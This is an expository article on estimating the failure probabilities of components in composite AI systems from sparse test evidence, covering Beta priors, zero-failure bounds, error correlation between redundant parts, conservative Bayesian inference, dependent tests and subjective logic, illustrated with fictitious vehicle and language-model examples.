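# Estimating the reliability of components in composite AI systems from sparse evidence

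## What it means for a component of an AI system to be reliable

A composite AI system combines several parts, at least some of them machine-learned models, to do one job. For example, an automated car combines a camera detector, a lidar detector (lidar measures distance with laser pulses) and a planner that uses their outputs to control braking and steering. A question-answering service may send a question to several language models and combine their answers. Whether people can trust the system depends on how often each part fails and how often parts fail together. Engineers usually have to estimate both from few or no observed failures.

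### Components, demands and failures

A component is a part of a system with its own inputs, outputs and definition of failure. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) treats every component as a smaller system with components of its own, down to the level at which the analyst cannot see any further structure or has no interest in it. Analysts usually stop early with a neural network, and few try to assign failure rates to single layers.

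In the same taxonomy, a failure is an event in which the delivered service deviates from correct service. A failure results from an error, which is a wrong state inside the system, and the cause of an error is a fault. Suppose a camera detector misses a person in a wheelchair on the road because its training data included too few people in wheelchairs. The gap in the training data is the fault. The miss is a failure of the camera detector, but it is only an error for the car as long as the lidar detector reports the same person. Avižienis and colleagues add that a service can fail because its specification described the function badly. This kind of failure matters more for learned components than for most software, since nobody can fully describe what a pedestrian looks like.

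A demand is one occasion on which a component must act correctly. For a component that detects pedestrians, a whole encounter with a pedestrian is a better unit than a single camera image. A car's camera may deliver 20 to 30 images a second, and Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, point out that consecutive images are strongly correlated. They assume that a car must travel between 1 and 10 metres before a new image counts as fresh evidence. An analyst who treated every image as a demand would count the same failure or success dozens of times.

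The failure probability of a component is the chance that it fails on a random demand, and its reliability is one minus this. Standards tend to define reliability over time instead. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, gives the ISO/IEC definition, which is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given period and under given conditions. If demands are independent, the chance of getting through a period without failure can be calculated from the failure probability and the number of demands. For example, a component that fails on one demand in 1,000 has a 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, chance of getting through 1,000 demands without failure.

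"Random" has no meaning until someone names the distribution from which the demands come. This distribution is the operational profile. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, define it as a probability density over all the inputs a component could receive, and obtain the failure probability of a classifier by adding up the density of every input that the classifier gets wrong:

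λ = ∫ I(x)·Op(x) dx

Here Op(x) is the density of input x in use, and I(x) is 1 if the classifier gets x wrong and 0 otherwise. A network with fixed weights therefore has different failure probabilities in a desert city and on a foggy coast. Dong and colleagues present λ as the machine-learning version of an older measure, the probability of failure on demand. It relies on the same assumption, that successive inputs are independent draws from the profile.

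### Task performance is a different quantity

Machine-learning engineers mostly report task metrics such as recall, which for a person detector is the share of the people present that it finds. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) reserves the word "performance" for such metrics and "reliability" for the probability that a safety-relevant component behaves correctly in a given situation. In its test case, a current object detector found 16,101 of 24,650 labelled people in a large set of driving images, a recall of 65%. If each labelled person were a separate demand on the detector, that rate would be far too low for use in a car. But over a whole encounter the detector gets many looks at the same pedestrian, so some of the misses in single images will not matter. Recall alone is not enough to work out how many, because misses in successive images tend to occur together. *CUBICS* does not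 estimate reliability over whole encounters. Its experiment counts each labelled person as one trial, so the reliability it estimates is the same quantity as recall.

Task metrics also mix harmless mistakes with dangerous ones. Dong and colleagues give the example of a traffic-light classifier, where mistaking red for green can kill someone but mistaking green for red only causes a short delay. Accuracy counts both mistakes equally, but a definition of failure can exclude the second.

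*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) splits the reliability of language-model agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools and taking actions, into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. In its tests of 15 models on two benchmarks, large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. This notion of reliability is broader than a failure probability. For example, the paper measures outcome consistency by running each task several times, taking the success rate p̂ on that task, and averaging (2p̂ − 1)² over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds on half the tasks and never on the other half scores 1, while one that succeeds half the time on every task scores 0. Both have a failure probability of 0.5, but a second attempt would help only the latter. A single failure probability doesn't capture this difference, so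 an estimate for a whole system has to account for it by separating the conditions in which a component fails or by measuring which components fail together.

### Why failures are scarce in the data

A good component rarely fails, and the rarer its failures are, the more demands a test needs to show that they are rare. Each demand needs a correct answer to compare the output with. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that labeling one road image takes 5 to 90 minutes, depending on whether the annotator draws boxes or outlines every object, and costs roughly 0.80 to 22.50 euros at German wages of 2019. At those rates, labeling a million test images would cost roughly 0.8 to 22.5 million euros.

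The component also changes while the evidence accumulates. Dong and colleagues describe a loop in which engineers assess a network, find it inadequate, retrain it and assess it again. After each retraining, the old test counts come from a network that is no longer in use, and how much weight to give them is a matter of judgement.

Bad conditions are rare, so test sets collected on ordinary roads contain few examples of them. Herd and colleagues had 4,242 observations of people on clear days but only 22 in fog at dawn or dusk, and a single observation of a truck on a foggy night, which the detector missed. Each combination of weather and light is an operating condition, one cell in a partition of the situations that the system meets. In some applications, data are scarce for the whole task. *Uncertainty Aware AI ML* (Kaplan, Cerutti and colleagues, 2018) describes a coalition that has just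 taken control of a city and wants software to recommend safe routes. A neural network would monitor a market for violence, and a probabilistic model would combine its output with other signs, but there is hardly any historical data to train either.

### A running example, and a rule for counting

In a fictitious example, a vehicle must stop for a pedestrian, and engineers have tested its three components separately. The camera detector missed the pedestrian in 2 of 1,000 encounters, and the lidar detector in 0 of 200. The planner, when given a correct report of a pedestrian, failed to order a stop in 0 of 500. The vehicle fails if both detectors miss the pedestrian or if the planner fails.

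The obvious estimate, failures divided by demands, gives 0.002 for the camera and zero for the lidar. Zero is not credible after 200 encounters. The engineers need a range of plausible values, and the usual tool is the Beta distribution, which spreads probability over all possible values of the unknown failure probability. The analyst starts its two parameters at 1, which makes every value between 0 and 1 equally plausible, then adds the number of failures to the first and the number of successes to the second. Kaplan and colleagues apply the same "count plus one" rule to any number of possible outcomes, using the Dirichlet distribution, which generalizes the Beta.

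After f failures in n demands, the distribution has mean m = (f + 1)/(n + 2) and variance m(1 − m)/(n + 3). The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures how spread out the distribution still is.

| Component | Failures / demands | Beta parameters (failure, success) | Mean failure probability | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera detector | 2 / 1,000 | 3, 999 | 0.0030 | 0.0017 |
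| Lidar detector | 0 / 200 | 1, 201 | 0.0050 | 0.0049 |
| Planner | 0 / 500 | 1, 501 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |

The lidar detector has a higher estimated failure probability than the camera detector, even though the lidar missed nothing and the camera missed twice. This is reasonable, because two hundred encounters without a miss are compatible with a failure probability of 0.005 as well as one of 0.0001. But the uniform prior is also an assumption, and it strongly affects the estimate when no failures have occurred. Without the 1 that the prior adds to the failure count, the lidar's mean failure probability would be zero.

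The Beta distribution separates two kinds of uncertainty that a single number combines. Even if we knew that the camera's failure probability was exactly 0.003, we could not predict whether it would miss the next pedestrian. This is chance variation, or aleatoric uncertainty, and testing cannot remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge about the failure probability itself, such as whether it is 0.001 or 0.005. The width of the distribution shows this uncertainty, and observing more demands reduces it.

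Kaplan and colleagues use a network that sorts inputs into two classes to illustrate the difference between evenly balanced evidence and a lack of evidence. If an input lies on the boundary, close to many training examples of both classes, the network should assign each class a probability of about one half, with low uncertainty. If an input lies far from all the training data, the network should report high uncertainty because there is little evidence for either class. A probability of one half could describe both cases, so it can't distinguish them on its own. This is one motive for subjective logic, a calculus that represents the amount of evidence as a separate number.

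However, the width of a Beta distribution reflects only the uncertainty that more demands of the same kind would reduce. If all 1,000 camera encounters took place in daylight, the distribution is narrow, but it may be centered on the wrong value for encounters at night.

### Series, parallel and k-out-of-n

How component failures affect a system depends on how the components are arranged. Components are in series if the system needs all of them to work. If their failures are independent, the system's reliability is the product of the component reliabilities. Ten such components, each failing on one demand in 100, make a system that fails on nearly one demand in ten. Components are in parallel if the system needs only one of them to work. If two components in parallel fail independently with probabilities p₁ and p₂, both fail with probability p₁·p₂, which is very small when p₁ and p₂ are small.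 This is the appeal of redundancy, the use of several components for the same task.

Between these lie k-out-of-n arrangements, which work if at least k of the n components work. Series is the case k = n and parallel the case k = 1. If all n components fail independently with the same probability p, the system works with probability

Σ C(n, j)·(1 − p)ʲ·pⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j components out of n. Gottschalk and colleagues explain why a designer might want a k above 1. If any one of several detectors can trigger the brakes, each added detector makes a missed pedestrian less likely and a false alarm more likely, and raising k shifts the balance back.

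The vehicle's two detectors are in parallel, and the pair is in series with the planner. Safety engineers often draw such a structure as a fault tree, with the system's failure at the top, component failures at the bottom and logic gates between them. Here an AND gate joins the failures of the two detectors, and an OR gate joins their combined failure to the planner's. Dong and colleagues work upward through such trees to compute the system's failure probability, and downward to find how high a failure probability each component can be allowed.

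A second example is a service that puts each question to three language models and returns the answer that at least two of them give. This is a 2-out-of-3 arrangement in which a demand is one question and a failure is a wrong answer. If each model is wrong on 10% of questions (again a fictitious figure) and their mistakes are independent, at least two are wrong on 2.8% of questions. On open-ended questions, two wrong models may give different answers, leaving no majority, and the service's owner must decide whether returning no answer counts as a failure.

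### Error correlation

Independence did a great deal of work in those figures. To drop it, write 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, so that each detector's record over the same encounters becomes a column of ones and zeros. The error correlation r is the Pearson correlation between the two columns. Its numerator, the covariance, is P(both fail) − p₁·p₂, and its denominator is the product of the two standard deviations, √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)). Rearranging gives

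P(both fail) = p₁·p₂ + r·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

When r = 0, only the product remains. Zero correlation is equivalent to independence for two yes-or-no events, but not for random quantities in general.

Small correlations have large effects when failures are rare. With failure probabilities of 0.003 for the camera and 0.005 for the lidar, close to the means in the table, both detectors miss in 15 encounters per million if r is 0, 54 if r is 0.01, and about 400 if r is 0.1. Gottschalk and colleagues consider correlations as low as 0.01 rare in nature, and the image classifiers they tested were well above that. The chance of a joint failure cannot fall below zero or exceed the smaller of the two failure probabilities, so r must lie between about −0.004 and 0.77 here, which leaves little room for a helpful negative correlation. The separate tests of the vehicle's detectors give no information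 about where in this range r lies.

With three components, pairwise correlations no longer determine how often a majority vote fails. Suppose each of the three language models is wrong on 10% of questions and every pair has an error correlation of 0.5. The right answer can then fail to win a majority on anywhere from 5.5% to 14.5% of questions, depending on how often all three models are wrong at once. At the upper end, the vote does worse than any one of the models alone.

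## What a handful of failures, or none, can show

The lidar detector in the running example missed no pedestrian in 200 encounters, which makes high failure probabilities implausible. If the true failure probability is p and the demands are independent, the probability of no failures in n demands is (1 − p)ⁿ. A detector with a failure probability of 5% would have had about a 0.004% chance of passing all 200, but one with a failure probability of 0.5% would have had a 37% chance.

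### The zero-failure bound

To turn this into a bound, the analyst picks a small risk α of accepting a bad component, usually 5%, and looks for the failure probability at which a component would pass all n demands with exactly that chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = α, so n = ln(α)/ln(1 − p) ≈ −ln(α)/p

The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For α = 5%, −ln(α) is almost exactly 3. It therefore takes about 3/p demands without a failure to claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p. Equivalently, n demands without a failure support an upper bound of about 3/n.

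When failures have occurred, the analyst instead looks for the p at which a component would fail f times or fewer with probability α. At 95% confidence, the 3 in 3/p then becomes 4.7 for one failure, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three. The vehicle's components come out as follows:

| Component | Failures / demands | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera detector | 2 / 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.63% |
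| Lidar detector | 0 / 200 | 0% | 1.5% |
| Planner | 0 / 500 | 0% | 0.6% |

In classical statistics, the lidar's bound means that a detector with a failure probability above 1.5% would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. The stronger claim, that there is a 95% probability that the lidar's failure probability is below 1.5%, requires a prior. With a uniform prior, the probability that the failure rate exceeds p after n failure-free demands is (1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹, which gives almost the same bound. So an engineer who reads the bound as a probability has in effect accepted the uniform prior.

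Small evaluations of language models need the same care. Suppose one of the three models in the question-answering service gets 2 of 100 test questions wrong. The usual error bar is p̂ ± 1.96·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed error rate and n is the number of questions. Here it runs from −0.7% to 4.7%, although an error rate can't be negative. If the model had made no errors, the bar would have had zero width, wrongly implying certainty that the error rate is zero. The formula assumes that the error count follows a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when there are few errors. The Beta distribution from a uniform prior gives a range of 0.6% to 7.0% for two errors, and the zero-failure bound gives an upper limit of 3.0% for none.

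Small differences between models are also weak evidence. If a second model gets 5 of another 100 questions wrong, the probability that it really is worse than the first is only about 85%, assuming uniform priors.

### How much testing strict claims would need

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied the zero-failure formula to driverless cars. They treated each mile as a demand and used the 2013 record of American drivers as the benchmark. They asked how many miles of test driving it would take to support each of three claims.

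| Claim, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The estimated rate is within 20% of the true rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than for human drivers, if it is in fact 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

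The first row uses 3/p again. The second row uses the uncertainty in a count of x failures, which is about 1.96/√x as a share of the count. Reducing this to 20% takes 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. The third row also requires an 80% chance that the test detects the improvement. A 50% chance would require about 5 billion miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. Google's fleet of 55 vehicles drove about 1.3 million miles autonomously between 2009 and 2015. Kalra and Paddock add that their figures are optimistic because the calculations treat the human death rate as fixed and known, although deaths per mile had fallen by more than a third since 1994.

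These mileages are for testing whole cars by the harm they cause. Tests of a single component can be faster, since a missed pedestrian counts as a failure of the detector whether or not anyone gets hurt. More frequent events take fewer miles to measure, and in the table crashes need less than a hundredth of the miles that deaths do. But an engineer who counts misses still has to work out how often a miss leads to a death.

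Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that the dependability requirements for the most critical software are often near or beyond the limit of what developers can achieve, and even more often beyond what anyone can demonstrate. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall that the argument was prompted by requirements for failure probabilities below 10⁻⁹ per hour. By the zero-failure formula, showing this with 95% confidence takes 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one copy of the system or 340 years for a thousand copies running in parallel.

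Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion in 1993, and *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) still cites them for the point that such demonstrations are often infeasible. Redundancy might help, since each component could then meet a looser target, but how much looser depends on how often the components fail together.

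Failure-free testing can demonstrate more modest targets. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives the example of the Sizewell B nuclear power plant in England, where the software-based protection system had a target of one failure in 1,000 demands and a hardwired backup had a target of one in 10,000. Demonstrating these targets at 99% confidence, where −ln(α) is 4.6, takes about 4,600 and 46,000 failure-free demands respectively. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood) describes the reliability levels that can be claimed with scientific justification as "relatively modest".

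*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, while another part of the standard recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

An engineer who cannot run enough tests has to use other evidence as well. For example, a detector may have worked well in another vehicle, or its developers may have followed a process that has produced good detectors before. In Bayesian statistics, such evidence goes into the prior, the distribution that describes the assessor's beliefs about the failure probability before the test. But a full prior assigns a probability to every possible range of values, and few assessors have evidence for that much detail. An assessor who chooses a convenient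 prior, such as the uniform distribution, specifies that detail without evidence.

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the few beliefs that the evidence can support, rather than a full prior. The method then considers every prior consistent with those beliefs and reports the most pessimistic result.

Suppose the engineers are 90% sure that a detector's failure probability X is at most 1 in 10,000, and have no further beliefs about it. This is a partial prior. It puts a probability of 0.9 on the interval from 0 to 0.0001 and 0.1 on the rest, but leaves open how the probability is spread within each interval. The detector then handles k demands without a failure, and the engineers want to know the chance that it will also handle the next m. For any particular prior, that chance is

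E[(1 − X)ᵏ⁺ᵐ] / E[(1 − X)ᵏ]

where E is the average over the prior. The numerator is the chance of getting through all k + m demands, and the denominator is the chance of getting through the first k.

There are infinitely many priors to search, but the problem soon becomes small. The ratio falls below some value φ exactly when

E[(1 − X)ᵏ·((1 − X)ᵐ − φ)] < 0

The left side is an average in which each possible value x contributes its prior probability times (1 − x)ᵏ·((1 − x)ᵐ − φ). The average is lowest when all the probability belonging to each interval is on the single value in that interval where this expression is lowest. The worst prior therefore uses only one point per interval, which reduces the search over all priors to a search for two numbers. Salako and Muhammad prove this for any number of intervals, and also for tests with failures.

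The position of each point follows from the same expression. If the failure probability is very low, the detector will probably survive the next m demands, which does the adversary no good. If it is very high, the detector would almost certainly have failed already, so the test has ruled it out. The most damaging value lies in between, where the detector could well have passed the test but is also likely to fail soon. Setting the derivative to zero gives the position y of this point:

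(1 − y)ᵐ = φ·k/(k + m)

In this example, the point for the lower interval is at its upper end, 0.0001, because the expression is still falling there. The other point is at y. Substituting both points into the ratio gives a second equation, and the two equations determine y and the worst-case chance φ. This is Salako and Muhammad's zero-failure result for a partial prior with two intervals.

For 1,000 failure-free demands and a claim about the next 1,000, y is about 0.00082. A detector with a failure probability of 0.0001 has a 0.905 chance of handling 1,000 demands without failing, and one with a failure probability of 0.00082 has a 0.44 chance. The successful test therefore lowers the probability of the worse value from 10% to about 5.1%. The chance of another 1,000 demands without a failure is then 0.949 × 0.905 + 0.051 × 0.44, or about 0.88.

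The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of testing and for a weaker belief. With a uniform prior, the chance is (k + 1)/(k + m + 1).

| Failure-free demands so far | Worst case with 90% belief | Worst case with 50% belief | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| 100,000 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

After 1,000 demands, the "conservative" answer is far more optimistic than the one from the uniform prior, because the uniform prior assigns a probability of only 0.0001 to the claim the engineers are 90% sure of. Most of the 0.88 comes from the engineers' belief, since the figure was already 0.81 before the first test.

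The order reverses with much more testing. The worst case can never exceed 0.905, however many demands the detector handles, because the partial prior allows the failure probability to be exactly 0.0001. To claim a higher figure, engineers must also justify a belief about failure probabilities below 0.0001.

A single failure would reduce the worst-case chance in this example to zero, no matter how many successes came before or after. The adversary can then move the 90% to a failure probability of exactly zero. The observed failure rules out that value, which leaves only the other 10%, and the adversary can place this as close to certain failure as it likes. Salako and Muhammad answer the complaint that this is too harsh by noting that the assessor's stated beliefs allow the adversary's choice. The remedy is to add a third interval, with evidence that the component is very reliable but not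 perfect.

They also compare the method with a uniform prior by dividing that prior into three intervals, with boundaries at one in a million and one in 10,000, and keeping only the probability of each. Claiming a 99% chance of handling the next 46 demands requires 4,602 demands without a failure under the full uniform prior, and 46,861 under the worst prior with the same three probabilities. With one failure, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320, and with two, to 13,855 and 75,760. Assuming the detailed shape of the uniform prior, for which there may be no evidence, therefore reduces the required testing by between 80% and 90%.

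The worst prior also depends on the claim. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that using the worst prior for one claim to assess another leads to unjustified optimism. In the example, after 1,000 failure-free demands, the worst prior puts all its probability on 0.0001 and 0.00082. If the engineers used it to assess the claim that the failure probability is at most 0.001, they would be 100% confident, since both values are below 0.001. The worst prior for that claim instead puts the 10% just above 0.001, which lowers their confidence to about 96%.

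### What could justify the 90%

The method keeps an assessor from adding unjustified detail to the prior, but it assumes the stated beliefs are correct. Salako and Muhammad concede that these beliefs will strongly influence the result when requirements are very strict, and that it is important to find situations where someone can justify them.

An assessor can judge the size of the assumption by how much testing it replaces. Starting from a uniform prior, an assessor would need about 23,000 failure-free demands to become 90% sure that the failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000. The lidar detector has had 200, so the rest of the support would have to come from other evidence. That evidence must not include the 200 encounters, or the assessor would count them twice.

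Salako and Muhammad list successful operation in other environments, detailed analysis of the code, and the quality of the development process as sources of evidence. Salako and Zhao describe an assessor who is 90% confident that the failure probability is at most 1 in 1,000, partly because a safety standard made this a strict requirement during development. The requirement alone is weak support, because it sets a target, and the assessment should determine whether the developers met it. The evidence would be stronger if the same developers had built many earlier systems to the same requirement and at least nine in ten had met it.

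Code analysis and past operating experience are harder to use as evidence of reliability for a learned component than for conventional software. Code analysis can find errors in the software that runs a neural network, but most of what the network does depends on its learned weights. Operating experience may come from another city, where the operational profile is different, or from before the last retraining, when the network had different weights.

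For some conventional software, assessors can assign a probability to the software having no faults. If the engineers' 90% belief were that the failure probability is exactly zero, the worst-case chance after 1,000 demands would be 0.97 instead of 0.88, and it would approach 1 with further testing. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, consider such a belief reasonable for a nuclear protection system that is simple enough to be free of faults. They reject it for driverless cars, which rely on imperfect machine learning for a complex task.

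A prior belief can make up for missing tests only to the extent that evidence supports it. The base rate in subjective logic raises the same issue, since it also has the most influence when observations are few.

### When successive tests are not independent

So far, each demand has counted as an independent trial, but in real tests the results often come in runs. Fog that hides one pedestrian from a camera will probably hide the next one too, and a program whose internal state has become corrupted may keep failing until someone restarts it. Successes can also come in runs because the test cases all happen to be easy, or because the procedure that checks the outputs overlooks failures.

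Salako and Zhao represent such runs with a model that Klotz published in 1973. It has two parameters, the overall failure probability x and the probability λ that a failure follows a failure. For the overall rate to stay at x, a failure must follow a success with probability (1 − λ)x/(1 − x). The chance of n demands without a failure is then

(1 − x)·(1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹

If λ equals x, the demands are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ. If λ is larger than x, both failures and successes cluster.

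Clustering makes it easier for a bad component to pass. If encounters are independent, a lidar detector that fails on 2% of them has a 1.8% chance of completing 200 without a failure. The chance rises to 13% if half of its failures are followed by another (λ = 0.5), and to 65% if nine in ten are (λ = 0.9). When x is small, n tests provide about as much information as (1 − λ)n independent ones. After 200 encounters without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the detector's failure rate is 1.5% if encounters are independent, 2.9% if λ is 0.5, and about 12% if λ is 0.9. The engineers cannot estimate λ from this test, because they would need to see how often one failure follows another, and the test had no failures.

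An assessor may think independence likely but not certain. Salako and Zhao therefore treat λ as unknown too. The assessor states one probability that successive outcomes are positively dependent and another that they are negatively dependent, meaning that failures and successes tend to alternate. Conservative Bayesian inference then finds the worst prior over both parameters.

In their example, three assessors have different Beta priors for the failure probability, all with a mean of 1 in 10,000. Before testing, they are 60%, 63% and 83% sure that the failure probability is at or below that mean. Each assigns a 5% probability to positive dependence and 5% to negative dependence. As failure-free tests accumulate, their worst-case confidence at first rises almost as it would under independence, then levels off and eventually falls towards zero. Any nonzero probability of positive dependence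 causes this fall, while negative dependence has no noticeable effect.

The cause is the extreme case λ = 1, in which a component either always fails or never does. Such a component passes any number of tests with probability 1 − x. If the tests are independent, however, any component with a nonzero failure probability will eventually fail. After enough successes, λ = 1 therefore becomes the better explanation. The tests then amount to a single successful trial, which is little evidence of a low failure probability.

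Salako and Zhao calculate how much the assumption of independence matters after 100,000 tests without a failure, for a system that cannot be free of faults. Under independence, the failure probability is below 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ with 99% confidence. If the assessor assigns a probability of just 0.35% to positive dependence, the 99% bound rises to 0.1, about 2,000 times higher. A system that fails one time in ten has a 90% chance of passing all 100,000 tests if its failures are perfectly clustered, so that the tests all pass or all fail together. That chance is only 37% for a system with independent failures and a failure probability of 1 in 100,000.

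Possible dependence between tests reduces confidence only to a limited extent if the system may be free of faults, since a fault-free system also passes any number of tests. With a 70% prior belief that the system is fault-free and a 5% prior belief in positive dependence, the worst-case confidence that its failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000 approaches 93% as it passes more tests.

A few failures can also help. If a component fails once and then succeeds a thousand times, its outcomes cannot be perfectly clustered, which rules out the most damaging explanation. In Salako and Zhao's example of driverless cars, confidence can then approach certainty, although each failure adds considerably to the miles required. This works only if the prior belief in a reliable system is stronger than the belief in positive dependence. Otherwise, a few isolated failures leave the worst-case confidence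 at zero however long the test continues.

The worst case is severe because it assigns all of the assessor's doubt to the most damaging kind of dependence. The Klotz model is also simple, in that each outcome depends only on the one before and the strength of that dependence never changes, so it cannot describe seasonal fog. But the calculation does show that the assumption of independence needs evidence. Beyond some point, a reason to believe that the successes do not all have the same cause is more useful than another thousand successes from the same procedure.

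Engineers can provide such reasons by drawing the vehicle's encounters from many separate drives, resetting the software between them, and planting known failures to see whether the checking procedure catches them. When testing language models, they can similarly avoid using many questions about the same document. If a test has five questions about each of 20 documents, and mistakes on the same document have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the measured error rate is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times as large as with independent questions. The 100 questions then measure the error rate about as precisely as 33 independent ones would.

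## How subjective logic records the amount of evidence

Once engineers have decided how many independent demands a test counts as, they need a way to pass on the result. A failure probability of 0.5% for the lidar detector would not, on its own, show that the estimate comes from only 200 encounters. Subjective logic records the amount of evidence by splitting a probability into a part that observations support and a part that remains uncertain.

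Audun Jøsang had the idea for subjective logic in 1996, when he was a doctoral student who needed a formal representation of trust and could not find one in the literature. His *Subjective Logic* (2013) illustrates the difference between balanced and missing evidence with heads on a fair coin and life on a planet in some solar system, two events that might both get a probability of 0.5.

### From counts to an opinion

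An opinion about a yes-or-no claim has four numbers: belief b, disbelief d, uncertainty u and base rate a. The first three add up to one. The base rate is the probability assumed for the claim before any evidence is counted. Here the claim is that a component acts correctly on a random demand. After r successes and s failures,

b = r/(r + s + W), d = s/(r + s + W), u = W/(r + s + W)

W is the prior weight, the number of observations the base rate counts for, and is usually 2. The expected probability of success is b + a·u, so the base rate a determines how much of the uncertainty u counts towards success. The rest counts towards failure, so the expected probability of failure is d + (1 − a)·u.

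With W = 2 and a = 0.5, the vehicle's components have these opinions:

| Component | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera detector | 0.9960 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | 0.30% |
| Lidar detector | 0.9901 | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.50% |
| Planner | 0.9960 | 0 | 0.0040 | 0.20% |

The last column matches the means of the Beta distributions calculated earlier, because each opinion corresponds to a Beta distribution with parameters r + W·a for success and s + W·(1 − a) for failure. The usual settings add one to each count.

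Before any test, u is 1 and the expected probability equals the base rate. Jøsang calls this a vacuous opinion. An opinion with u = 0 is "dogmatic", because reaching it would take infinitely many observations.

The conversion also works backwards, with r = W·b/u and s = W·d/u. It can therefore be used to check opinions that people state without counting successes and failures. An engineer who assigns a component a belief of 0.9, no disbelief and an uncertainty of 0.1 is claiming as much evidence as 18 successes in 18 demands.

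The uncertainty u depends only on the number of demands, so it is wrong if the engineers miscount them. If half of the lidar's failures would be followed by another failure, its 200 encounters provide about as much evidence as 100 independent ones, and u should be 2% instead of 1%.

The spread of the Beta distribution depends on its mean m as well as on u, so u is also not a margin of error. The variance is m(1 − m)·u/(W + u). The lidar has a u of 1%, twice its expected failure probability, and the standard deviation of its failure probability is 0.5 percentage points. A component that failed on half of 200 demands would have the same u but a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The lidar's estimate is still much less precise in relative terms, because its standard deviation is as large as the estimate itself.

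### A model with three urns

Müller and Buchholz (2021), in *Subjective logic reasoning*, apply subjective logic to automated cars that exchange information with each other. They report that other researchers had been quite doubtful about the theory, and they offer a more intuitive derivation using three urns.

The first urn contains red and black balls in unknown proportions. An engineer draws a sample and puts it into a second urn, which already contains W green balls. A third urn contains red and black balls in proportions set by the base rate. The engineer then draws repeatedly from the second urn. Each red or black ball goes back with another of the same colour. Each green ball goes back with a ball of whatever colour the engineer draws from the third urn.

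After many draws, the share of red balls in the second urn settles near a fixed value. This value differs each time the engineer repeats the whole procedure from the same sample, and the values follow the Beta distribution that corresponds to the opinion. The uncertainty u is the share of green balls at the start.

For the lidar, let red stand for success and black for failure. The second urn then starts with 200 red balls and 2 green ones. A black ball can be added only after the engineer draws a green one, which has a probability of about 1% on the first draw. If half the balls in the third urn are black, the probability that the first added ball is black is about 0.5%, which is the lidar's expected failure probability.

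Müller and Buchholz present the model as a way to handle small samples. Three tosses of a fair coin cannot produce heads exactly half the time, so the observed frequency must be wrong. After two heads and one tail, the opinion that the coin lands heads has a belief of 0.4, a disbelief of 0.2 and an uncertainty of 0.4. With a base rate of 0.5, the expected probability is 0.6, the same as ordinary Bayesian updating gives from a uniform prior. The repeated drawing adds no evidence, because every new ball copies either the sample or the prior. It only shows how wide a range of proportions remains plausible given the sample.

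### More than two outcomes

A test can have more than two outcomes. Suppose one of the three language models in the question-answering service gives 40 right answers, 6 wrong answers and 4 refusals on 50 questions. Each outcome has its own base rate and its own belief, which is its count divided by 50 + W. With W = 2 and equal base rates, the uncertainty is 3.8% and the expected probability of a wrong answer is 12.8%. Such an opinion corresponds to a Dirichlet distribution, in which the parameter for each outcome is its count plus W times its base rate.

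The usual prior weight, W = 2, gives a uniform prior only for two outcomes with equal base rates. A uniform prior over k outcomes requires W = k, which Kaplan and colleagues use. Jøsang, Cho and Chen (2022), in *Noninformative Prior Weights for Dirichlet PDFs*, object that this gives the prior too much influence when there are many outcomes. If one of 100 possible outcomes occurs 100 times in a row, its expected probability is still only about one half.

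They propose a weight that starts at k and falls towards 2 as observations accumulate. After R observations it is

W = (k + 2kR)/(1 + kR)

With 100 possible outcomes, a single observation reduces the prior weight W from 100 to about 3. The formula gives sensible estimates both with no data and with a lot of data, but the prior changes with the amount of data, so the result is not a Bayesian update from a fixed prior.

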